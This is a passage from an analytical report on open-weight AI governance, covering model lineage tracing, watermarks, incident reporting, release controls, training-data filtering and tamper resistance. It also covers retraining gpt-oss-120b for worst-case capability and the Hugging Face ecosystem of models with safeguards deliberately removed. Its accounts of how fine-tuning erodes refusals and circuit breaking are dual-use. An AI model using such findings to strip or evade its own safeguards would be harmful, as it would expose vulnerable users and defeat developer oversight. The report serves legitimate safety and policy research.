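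Neither measure counts violations. When evidence of a restriction is lost, outsiders can no longer check compliance, but the loss does not prove misuse. The app maker might obey the developer's terms without publishing them, and the terms may still legally bind it, although their enforceability is a separate question. A model with perfect documentation could still encourage a teenager to self-harm. The figures also cover only one registry at one time, and they depend on links that uploaders disclosed or that researchers could guess from names, so they would not include a derivative whose maker concealed its parent.

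### Software packages and simulated remedies

To test whether the same thing happens in other open ecosystems, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, the public index of Python software packages. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute derived software to keep its terms, and scored the licences of dependent packages from 0 (permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL). The average score fell to 0.53 after one hop and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through hop five. It rose at hop six, but that figure is based on only 80 packages.

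Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how packages refer to one another. A package lists the others it needs in a machine-readable file, so anyone can follow the references, whereas altered weights come with no such list unless the uploader writes one. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it. The package figures measure how strict the known licences were and exclude packages without a known licence, so they don't show what share of packages can be audited. Strictness also fell by almost half at the first hop. The figures do show that licence terms in an open ecosystem need not disappear with distance.

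The researchers also simulated rules that a registry might apply to models with missing licence information. Under an inheritance rule, such a model takes the strictest known terms among its ancestors. Under mandatory declaration, it inherits terms where it can, and otherwise the registry labels it restrictive. The table shows the average distance of the governance horizon, in hops, when the rule covers different shares of the models with missing information.

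| Enforcement | Inherited licence | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

A stricter version of the inheritance rule, which applied only when all the ancestors with known terms agreed, gave almost the same results. Inheritance achieves little at moderate enforcement because many lineages contain no ancestor with a recognisable licence to inherit. Each unlabelled model also makes its descendants ambiguous. Results at 75% varied widely around the averages, from 8 hops to more than 30 for mandatory declaration, depending on which models the rule happened to reach.

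The simulation probably overstates the benefit of mandatory declaration, because it counts any model with a default label as auditable, even if nobody upstream ever imposed a restriction. In the example chain, the rule would make the hobbyist fill in the licence field, but the app maker needed to know that nobody had tested the refusals. Xu and colleagues regard declarations as useful mainly in the first few hops. For longer lineages they favour records that stay with the model, such as signed histories or licence information embedded in the weights, though they describe these techniques as immature.

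### Inferring a lineage from the weights

When documentation is missing, the weights may still show where a model came from. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes using such evidence to fill in a public map of models and their relationships.

The simplest test establishes whether two models share an ancestor. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) treats this as a statistical question about whether two sets of weights began from separate random starting points. It notes that someone could defeat simple comparisons by reordering a model's internal units. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, offer a comparison that survives this kind of disguise. In most language models, each block of layers adds a correction to its input. Thakur and Khoury multiply the matrices that produce the correction to get a single matrix *M* with *d* rows and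 columns. Training gives this matrix a similar diagonal pattern in unrelated models, so they subtract that part:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) I,

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix. They then compare what remains, block by block. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0. The score separated the two groups perfectly on small test models, and it correctly classified three documented relatives of LLaMA-2 and seven unrelated models of the same design.

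Both papers treat a model trained from scratch to imitate another model's answers as unrelated to that model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that such a model can still share its teacher's weaknesses, so an auditor should not assume that a model classed as unrelated is free of them.

Shared ancestry also doesn't establish which model came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) determines the direction using a third model from the same family, called a witness. Suppose the hobbyist and another fine-tuner both start from the developer's model and change it by the same amount in unrelated ways. The directions from the developer's model to the two derivatives are then at right angles, with a cosine of 0. The directions from the hobbyist's model to the developer's model and to the other derivative are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of about 0.71. The model with the lower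 cosine is probably the parent.

More generally, let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two sets of changes, and let λ be the size of the hobbyist's changes divided by the size of the other fine-tuner's. The cosine seen from the parent is ρ, and the cosine seen from the hobbyist's model is

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ).

The method gives the right answer when ρ is less than λ/2. It can fail if the hobbyist changed the model much less than the other fine-tuner did, or if the two changed it in similar ways. For example, with λ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.15, the cosine is 0.15 measured from the parent and 0.05 measured from the child, so the method would swap parent and child.

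Across 176 language models in 16 families, Li and colleagues identified a model's parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions with one witness, and in over 99% when they averaged all available witnesses. An earlier method from *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), which had reconstructed a graph of more than 500 models, was right 74.4% of the time on the same 176 models. The new method also remained accurate when the researchers simulated 8-bit compression. It usually placed a merged model below the family's base model, but it cannot identify which models were merged. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from public Hugging Face records, tested mostly direct children of base models, and make no claims about deliberate tampering.

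The developer or the registry could run these comparisons on the hobbyist's and the converter's public files, after unpacking the compressed file into a common format. Nobody outside the company could run them on the app maker's private copy.

### Inferring a lineage from a model's answers

Someone who can only query a model has less evidence to work with. A fine-tuned model's answers tend to stay close to its parent's, and *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses this similarity to test for descent, with experiments on over 600 models. When Li and colleagues tried the test on their own collection, it detected 146 of 160 true relationships and raised one false alarm in 2,400 unrelated pairs. *TokenPrint* (2026) reports that comparing outputs narrowed a group of models to a few relatives but could not easily distinguish the parent from close alternatives. A researcher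 testing the teenager's app might therefore learn which family its model belongs to, although the app's instructions and filters could distort the comparison.

In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole family trees of models without looking at the weights. Their method requires the probability that a model assigns to a given text. Fine-tuning a model makes it assign higher probability to the training texts, and models derived from it keep much of this increase.

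Suppose someone trains the companion model further on bedtime stories. Compared with the companion model, the new model finds only the stories more probable. Compared with the developer's original, it finds both the stories and the affectionate dialogue more probable. The companion model is therefore the likelier parent. For each possible parent, Ogawa and colleagues calculate the score

s = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δₘᵢₙ|),

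where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest changes across all the training tasks and δₘᵢₙ is the lowest. If the stories gain 0.8 and the dialogue gains nothing relative to the companion model, its score is 0.8. If the gains relative to the developer's original are 0.8 and 0.7, its score is only 0.1. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

The researchers tested this on 25 trees they built themselves, with seven or nine models each. The method identified 74% of parents correctly when they had the actual training texts, and 55.8% when they had only similar texts. A simpler comparison of answers scored 62.0% and 50.7% in the same two cases. When they compared the weights instead, they recovered every link in these trees, but not its direction.

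Ogawa and colleagues assume that no intermediate model is missing, which is a demanding assumption for a public ecosystem, where people delete models and companies keep private ones. If the hobbyist had withdrawn the companion model, the method would have to assign the story model another parent, perhaps the developer's original. An investigator would then overlook the step that weakened the refusals. The method also requires a complete list of the training tasks, does not handle merged models, and treats fine-tuning as the only kind of descent, which leaves out the converter. To use the main version, an investigator must also know the base model, although the researchers offer a way to estimate it.

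### Watermarks, fingerprints and file hashes

A watermark is a mark that a developer adds to a model before release, either in the weights or as an unusual response to a secret input. A fingerprint is a distinctive trait the model already has, such as the patterns that Thakur and Khoury compare. The difference matters for models already in circulation, because nobody can add a watermark to copies that other people hold.

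Watermarks also tend to disappear as a model is modified. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey that found no scheme that reliably survives both fine-tuning and pruning (deleting less important weights). *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that further training can overwrite marks in the weights and change the responses that other marks depend on. Some fingerprints have the same weakness. The developer's watermark might therefore disappear when the hobbyist trains the model, even though the hobbyist isn't trying to remove it.

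Shang and colleagues propose that a trusted authority should settle disputes about whether one model descends from another. The person claiming to own the parent model would submit it with supporting evidence, and the authority would obtain the suspect model's weights, through the courts if necessary. It would then check whether the differences between the two models are consistent with what the suspect model has kept and lost of the parent's knowledge. The procedure is meant to expose both hidden descent and false claims, such as presenting a model's grandparent as its parent. It suits ownership disputes better than urgent safety problems, and it can be used only after a suspect model has been identified.

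A file hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one weight changes the code. Hashes therefore can't be used to trace altered models, but they are very good for identifying exact copies. The app maker's private copy has the same hash as the converter's public file. If the app maker recorded that hash, an investigator could find the page the copy came from without receiving the weights or any conversations.

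### Incident and flaw reports

Somebody has to observe a model in use to learn whether it is harming anyone, because none of these techniques reveals that. An incident report describes harm that has occurred or nearly occurred, while a flaw report describes a condition that could cause harm, such as weakened refusals.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, examined the state of such monitoring for NIST, the US standards agency, which published their work in March 2026 as AI 800-4. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. They divide monitoring into six categories:

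- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, including the reliability of its servers
- human factors, such as the quality of its interactions with people
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws and other rules
- large-scale effects on people.

The app maker could do well in some categories and badly in others. For example, its servers could run perfectly while its AI companion replied approvingly to messages about self-harm. Only someone who examined the conversations would notice the problem.

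Even then, the information might not reach anyone else. Rao and colleagues found that the channels for sharing information along the supply chain are immature. Developers, hosts and service providers each have part of the information, and a developer may not learn how people use its model unless a business that deploys it monitors that use and reports the results. No central body receives reports of flaws, and participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security weakness. Existing incident databases each apply their own criteria and rely heavily on news coverage for reports. One participant pointed out that it is often unclear what the recipient of a report should do with it.

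Privacy limits how much reporting can improve. Conversation logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and even with names removed, the times and details in a report may identify someone. A teenager's messages about self-harm are extremely sensitive. The app maker could instead report the file's hash, the type of failure and an artificial conversation that reproduces it.

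Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how often reports fail to reach the intended recipient. They also studied the monitoring of individual AI systems and excluded the spread of models through the wider economy. NIST (2026) lists basic questions that remain unsettled, including how often to monitor and whether the level of risk should determine the approach.

### Who would have learned what in the example chain

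The signals differ in who can read them as well as in what they reveal.

| Signal | Who could read it | What it would have revealed | What it would have left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card and licence | Anyone who visits the page | Declared parent, type of training, stated terms | Whether the refusals survived |
| Download counts | Publishers, registry, public | Growing interest in the corrected version | The app's continued use of the old one |
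| Comparison of weights | Anyone with both files | Descent from the developer's model | How the derivative behaves |
| Comparison of answers | Anyone who can query the model enough | The likely family | The exact parent |
| Surviving watermark | The developer, or anyone it gives the test to | Descent from the marked model | Who made the changes |
| File hash | App maker, and anyone it tells | That the app runs the converter's exact file | Whether altered versions share the flaw |
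| Conversations | App maker | Encouragement of self-harm | Which other apps have the same flaw |
| Complaint from the parents | Whoever receives it | Harm to one user | Which model was responsible |

The app maker has the clearest evidence of danger, but the registry and the developer can more easily work out who else is at risk. If each party has to pass reports up the chain to the next, fewer get through at each step, just as fewer fixes get through on the way down.

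Most of these steps are unnecessary if the report includes the file's hash. The parents complain to the app maker, which sends the hash and an artificial test conversation to the registry. The registry finds the converter's page and compares the weights with those of other models in the family. It can then alert the developer and the makers of related files, who can run the same test on their own models. The techniques for this exist, at least for files in compatible formats. But the app maker has to be willing to report a problem with its own product, and someone at the registry has to be responsible for dealing with it.

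## What the developer can control before and after release

Suppose the registry forwards the parents' complaint, and the developer confirms that ordinary fine-tuning weakens its model's refusals. If the developer ran the only copy on its own servers, it could correct or withdraw the model that day. But its best opportunities to control the model came before it published the weights, and now it can only correct its own copy and ask everyone else to correct theirs.

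### Five controls that change at release

People normally use a hosted model through the developer's servers, so every message passes through a point the developer controls. Publishing the weights removes that point because people can then run the model elsewhere. The table draws on comparisons by Casper and colleagues and in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

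| Control | Hosted model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The developer screens messages and replies, and users cannot switch the filter off | The developer can supply a filter, but anyone running the model can leave it out |
| Customer checks | The developer can verify customers and close accounts | The developer can restrict its own downloads, but not the copies that others share |
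| Monitoring | The developer can look for misuse in the traffic on its servers | The developer sees download counts, public derivatives and whatever people report |
| Patching | One update reaches every user | Each person with a copy decides whether to adopt the update |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off or restore an earlier version | The developer can stop distributing the model, but existing copies still work |

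After release, the developer still has a goal and some knowledge of how the model works, but it loses most of its ability to act on the model and to find out what the model is doing. These are Ashby's four conditions for control.

A developer that hosts its model can act on problems found after release, though hosting does not guarantee good control. OpenAI needed outside evaluators to find the flaws in its GPT-4o update, but it could then undo the update. It could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b for the same flaws. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and customers can use this service to override its safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that a provider can detect abuse of its own fine-tuning service and cut off the customer, but can do neither when people train downloaded weights.

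A developer can also both host a model and publish its weights. The developer's controls then cover only the people who use its hosted service, and a customer it bans can download the model instead.

### Release as an irreversible control action

An analyst applying STPA to a hosted model would examine filtering, patching and withdrawal as separate control actions that the developer can repeat and correct. For an open-weight model, most of the developer's influence depends on a single action, the release. The developer can reverse a decision to withhold the model, but not a decision to publish it.

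The developer therefore has to consider every model that someone could make from the weights, as well as the file it tested. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, asks developers to assess a whole range of possible variants. Rare failures matter in such a range. If each derivative has a probability *q* of losing its refusals, and the derivatives are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* derivatives loses them is

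1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each of 300 derivatives independently has a 1% chance of being weakened, an illustrative figure, the chance that at least one is weakened is about 95%. This does not mean anyone will be harmed, since the weakened derivative may have no users. But a popular one can be built into many apps, and its users need no technical skill to run it.

The hobbyist's accident in the example chain has a basis in research. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes evidence that well-meaning people can weaken a model's safeguards through small, apparently harmless changes, and that standard evaluations often miss the damage. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues observed something similar when they trained several models further on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They tested several safeguards, including circuit breaking, which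 developers add after the main training to scramble a model's processing of dangerous material. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, although the new text was unrelated to the dangerous subject. The experiment concerned knowledge of biology, so it does not show how fast a model would lose its refusals about self-harm.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material, so that later training has nothing to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and filtering the data to try to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. Software searched the documents for terms from a list, and the strictest filter removed every document with at least two of them, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. In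 a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final phase and kept those it judged harmless. The second program used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with questions about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and their general abilities did not suffer. The researchers then trained the models on text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 weight updates, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards added after training. Training on WikiText did not restore the missing knowledge either.

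O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They do not consider 10,000 training steps many, since someone who can run 100 can probably run far more. Good training text may be harder to obtain, and the data and questions used in the experiment cost their creators more than $200,000. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped to prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied information together. The models were also small and had not been trained to hold conversations.

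Filtering training data seems to suppress knowledge better than behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because precise scientific facts come from few documents, whereas a model can be abusive or compliant without specialised knowledge.

The first hazard in the example chain is that an app encourages a user in crisis to self-harm or explains how, and this distinction separates the two cases. Filtering might make the explanation less likely, but it would do little to stop a companion from congratulating a teenager on a dangerous decision, because that takes no special knowledge. Removing every discussion of self-harm might even make the model worse at recognising a crisis.

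OpenAI had less success with filtering. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss-120b and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. The paper compares the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. When neither model refused to answer, gpt-oss-120b did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

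The two results are compatible. Halving a dataset is much weaker than removing nearly every relevant document, and a model may learn the same facts from the half that remains. The two models in the OpenAI comparison may also have differed in other ways, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained matched models with and without filtering. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, but that its success may depend on details of the method, which developers often don't report. Stephen Casper also co-led the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, so their conclusion is not entirely independent.

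Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering training data can limit a model's hacking ability, because attackers and defenders rely on closely related skills. A developer that wants a model to program well can hardly remove all the material that would be useful for hacking.

### Training a model to resist modification

Developers can also add safeguards after the main training and try to make them survive later changes. Some methods expose the model to simulated tampering during training. Others, known as unlearning, try to remove the model's knowledge of a subject.

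Researchers disagree about how long such safeguards last. Casper and colleagues note that the inventors of these safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers tested them, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps. Safeguards that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in testing. A safeguard may withstand one kind of modification and fail against another, and small differences in the tester's settings can change the result. The people who design a safeguard have usually trained their models against a narrow range of tampering, so outsiders who try other kinds are likely to find that it performs worse.

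Training may also be unable to remove knowledge that a model has already acquired. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites evidence that unlearning hides dangerous knowledge without erasing it. If so, later training only has to restore the knowledge in an unlearned model, whereas a filtered model would have to learn it from scratch. This would explain why the effects of filtering lasted so much longer in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.

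Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make undoing it burdensome. How much resistance is enough depends on who is modifying the model. A determined attacker can keep training until the safeguard fails. A hobbyist who trains a model on affectionate dialogue has no wish to weaken its refusals, so in that case a safeguard that survived ordinary training would be enough. Circuit breaking failed after training on encyclopedia articles, which suggests that developers cannot yet rely on even this level of resistance.

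Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten popular language model families released in 2025, each the most downloaded from a different organisation. Six developers reported selecting training data for safety, and none reported training the model to resist tampering. Some may have done such work without publishing it.

### Testing the worst version someone could make

A developer cannot test every future derivative, but it can try to build a particularly dangerous one and test that. Wallace and colleagues did this before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, training the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Their imagined attacker had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not have trained a comparable model from scratch.

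Tests of a released model are a poor guide to what its derivatives can do. On one biology test, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version did better than human experts. A developer that tested only the original might have mistaken the refusal for a lack of ability. On a different test, of finding errors in laboratory procedures, the retrained model still did worse than the experts.

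Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. In OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two performed about equally. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the threshold in biology, chemistry or hacking.

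This is much better evidence than an ordinary test of the released file, but it comes from a company deciding whether to publish its own product. It also reflects the methods available in August 2025. People can later combine the same weights with better tools and training methods, so the worst case may become worse after release. The developer of a hosted model could repeat the test and tighten access, while the developer of an open-weight model could repeat the test but use the result only to inform its next release and warn others.

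Harmless fine-tuning is worth testing as well as deliberate misuse. The developer in the example chain could have fine-tuned its model on affectionate dialogue, role-play and other harmless material that hobbyists often use, then repeated its refusal tests. This would have needed no specialist data and might have exposed the weakness before the hobbyist downloaded anything. If no available safeguard survived the fine-tuning, the developer could at least have warned fine-tuners and recommended a test.

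Such evaluations are rare. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four approaches suited to the particular risks of open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

### Staged release and GLM-5.3

A developer can postpone the irreversible step by giving a few people access first. During that time, it can still filter, monitor, correct and withdraw the model, and learn from the people who use it.

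Z.ai did this with its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's hacking ability grew faster than its developers expected in the later stages of training. The model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, slightly above the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a harder test of turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, it scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor and more than 76% for each closed model.

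Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings during that time. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a weight release. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, which gave some defenders a chance to fix them.

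The delay did not reduce the later loss of control. Axios reports that Z.ai admitted it would not be able to control how people used or modified the published model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's continuing requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. By early September, the GLM-5.3 page on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month, three fine-tuned derivatives and 37 compressed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that the model could still turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the updates.

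Two weeks may be enough for the developer to find an obvious flaw or warn the maintainers of important software, but it is short compared with the lag between open-weight and closed models. AISI estimated that recent open-weight models trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, and it regards that gap as time for defenders to prepare. A staged release can add to that time, but only if the developer is willing to extend the delay when the early tests go badly.

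A developer could preserve control for longer by keeping part of the model on its own servers or tying the model to approved hardware. Casper and colleagues see these as possible intermediate stages but doubt they are practical yet. Splitting a model makes it slower, and users might be able to reconstruct the hidden part. A model that people cannot run independently is also not open-weight in the usual sense.

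### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published general guidance on such decisions, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers only models near the limits of current capability, and it adapts an earlier framework that often assumed the developer would still control the model after release. Developers are to judge risk along four dimensions:

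- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what oversight people use the model
- the threat source, which may be a malicious person, a human error or the model itself
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do to make harm possible
- societal resilience, or how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

Developers of open-weight models have to assess the capability that a well-resourced person could extract by modifying the model. They also have to allow for more varied settings and more potential attackers. The framework therefore treats an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a hosted one. A model crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb. There is no formula for this, so two developers could reach different conclusions about the same model. Resilience also varies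 between countries, and published weights can reach all of them.

The assessment places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Assessment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if people modify the model | Publish the weights with documentation, and monitor the effects where possible |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and the hosting sites | Release in stages, limit access to approved users, or offer a hosted service while evaluation continues |
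| Red | The model crosses a line the framework defines as unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate the model again |

The yellow zone differs most from its equivalent for hosted models, where a developer can manage the risk with customer checks, filters and supervision. Once the weights are public, those measures no longer bind anyone who runs a copy. A yellow rating is therefore mainly a reason to delay or restrict publication. If a published model is later found to belong in the red zone, the only remedy in the framework is a response from the rest of the ecosystem.

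The framework deliberately omits loss-of-control and systemic risks from its list of risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open weights make these worse than closed release does. They are to be added if such evidence appears. This keeps the list focused on what openness changes. But the red lines taken from the earlier framework include loss of control, so a developer could have to suspend a release over a risk that isn't on the list. The framework also classes the spread of a shared flaw through many applications as an accident risk, although many people would call it systemic.

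A stronger reason to include openly released models in a hazard analysis is that open release limits what anyone can do about a loss of control, even if it makes one no more likely. The provider of a hosted model may be able to shut it down if it misbehaves, but nobody can shut down every copy of a published model. Evidence is also harder to collect when the developer cannot see how people use its model, so a lack of evidence is less reassuring than for a hosted service. STPA is a worst-case method, so its analysts would not wait for such evidence.

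The framework would offer the teenager only limited protection. The developer's general-purpose chat model might not be capable enough to fall within the framework's scope, and the red lines mainly concern large-scale threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The most useful provision for the example chain is the green-zone condition that modified versions must also be acceptable. A developer that took this condition seriously would test whether harmless fine-tuning weakens the model's safeguards, a risk identified in the framework.

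### Marginal risk and the benefits of openness

The case for releasing a model despite these problems often rests on its marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that openness should be judged by marginal risk, and acknowledges that a release may reduce a risk as well as increase it. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one deprives them of its benefits while offering little protection. A developer also has more reason to focus on marginal risk when it cannot intervene after release, which is why OpenAI gave it more weight for gpt-oss-120b than for its earlier models.

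Wallace and colleagues found that on most biology tests an existing open-weight model scored about as well as the released version of gpt-oss-120b. Their retrained version was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but only by small margins, and the real difference may have been even smaller because they had not retrained the competing models in the same way. They concluded that releasing the model might add slightly to biological risk without significantly advancing what was possible.

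The result of such a comparison depends heavily on the baseline. An existing closed model with the same ability is a weaker argument for release than an existing open-weight model, because the closed model's provider can filter requests, ban customers and correct mistakes. Publishing the weights makes the ability available without those controls. Small increases in risk can also add up across releases, as in Rasmussen's drift.

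Open models also have benefits regardless of how risky the alternatives are. Organisations can run a model on their own computers without sending private data to its developer, and they can adapt it to languages and professions that large companies neglect. AISI points out that a provider cannot change or discontinue a model that someone has already downloaded. This prevents a recall, but it also protects people who depend on the model. Casper and colleagues warn that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power.

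Safety research benefits directly from open weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, found that most studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internal workings required access to the weights. Outsiders can use that access to check a developer's claims, and they need it to compare weights and reveal a model's hidden lineage. There is less evidence about benefits to the wider economy. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute, so they had to infer the models' likely value from research on open science and open-source software.

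Openness can also help defenders in an emergency. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, to investigate a security breach after safeguards kept leading US models from helping. A closed provider could have made an exception for a trusted customer, but Hugging Face did not have to wait for a provider's approval.

In the example chain, the developer has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It could first offer the chat model as a hosted service, test whether the refusals survived harmless fine-tuning, and publish the weights once they did or the remaining risk seemed acceptable. A hobbyist could still build a warmer companion, though some months later. If the refusals never survived, the developer would have to decide whether the benefits justified a release that other people would need to make safe.

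## Hosting sites, format converters and computing providers as points of control

Once the weights are public, the developer cannot stop people from using them, but most users still depend on a few intermediaries. They download the files from hosting sites, usually in a version that someone else has compressed, and the largest models need computers that few people own. These intermediaries can restrict use without the developer's help. Their effect depends on how much of the traffic passes through them and how easily people can go elsewhere.

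### A few accounts make most of the compressed copies

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, published by 10a Labs, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) looked for models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. They searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that each hold a model or dataset), dating from January 2024 to early March 2026, and used OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to sort them.

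| Class | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original model with its safeguards removed | 3,471 |
| Compressed copy of such a model | 8,164 |
| Merged model | 547 |
| Malicious dataset | 178 |
| False match | 5,367 |

At least 1,055 accounts made the originals, and 61% of them published only one. Converting is far more concentrated. Three converters made 4,205 of the compressed copies, or 52%, and the largest alone made 2,905. The third-largest describes itself as part of the largest one's team, so the three may be only two independent operations. Converters work from public files, and some take requests from users. The largest has a request page with about 3,000 discussions.

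The researchers also searched the software-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models. The instructions for 43% of them mentioned Ollama, a program and registry for running models on one's own computer. Only 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of models, which Ollama makes available with a single command, powered 30% of the applications. GPT-5 classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, such as tools for committing fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could have served legitimate or harmful purposes.

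New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Most of this growth came before November 2025, when a new tool made it much easier to strip safeguards. Originals then rose from about 89 a month to 338. Garcia and colleagues conclude that the number of applications depends more on how easily people can install a model than on how many models exist. The timing supports this conclusion, but they did not compare these applications with ordinary AI software, which may have grown just as fast.

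GPT-5 classified each repository once, and nobody checked its answers against human judgement. A similar study of image models, by Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) in *Monet*, checked a sample of 500 and found that its GPT-5 classifier was right about 90% of the time. A similar error rate here would probably not change the finding that a few converters dominate. The 25% figure is less certain, because it depends on a judgement about what each application is for. The counts are of repositories, so two compressed versions of one model count twice, and they exclude private copies and other registries.

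The search relied heavily on names and descriptions that advertise missing safeguards, so it would have missed the companion model in the example chain, whose refusals the hobbyist weakened by accident.

### What a takedown would leave behind

If Hugging Face removes one original, an average of 2.4 compressed copies remain. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while the rest averaged about two. The table shows the effects larger takedowns would have before any re-uploads.

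| Action on Hugging Face | Repositories removed | Originals left | Compressed copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every original | 3,471 | 0 | 8,164 |
| Remove the three largest converters' copies | 4,205 | 3,471 | 3,959 |
| Do both | 7,676 | 0 | 3,959 |

Acting against three converters would therefore remove more files than acting against over a thousand producers, and those files would be the ones that run on ordinary hardware. Converters are thus an efficient place to intervene, but the effect might not last. As long as the originals remain, another converter can compress them again, and much of that work is automated. The study also doesn't show how many models would lose their only compressed version. If other converters had already compressed the popular models, users might hardly notice.

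Triangle104, a large converter that had made 936 of the copies, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models after the researchers had collected their data. Garcia and colleagues do not say who removed the profile and models. They state that the models persist as copies elsewhere, but they give no count. The effect of the disappearance is therefore unclear. A useful follow-up would record how many of the 936 were still available in compressed form a month later and how many applications had stopped working.

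The evidence is better for image models. Wang and colleagues searched eight sites and found 23,947 models advertised for purposes that at least one major site prohibits or restricts, mostly generating sexual content but also imitating copyrighted characters. About 41% were copies mirrored from another site. An index called CivArchive listed 8,318 of them, and 997 of these (12%) were still available there after the image-model site Civitai removed them.

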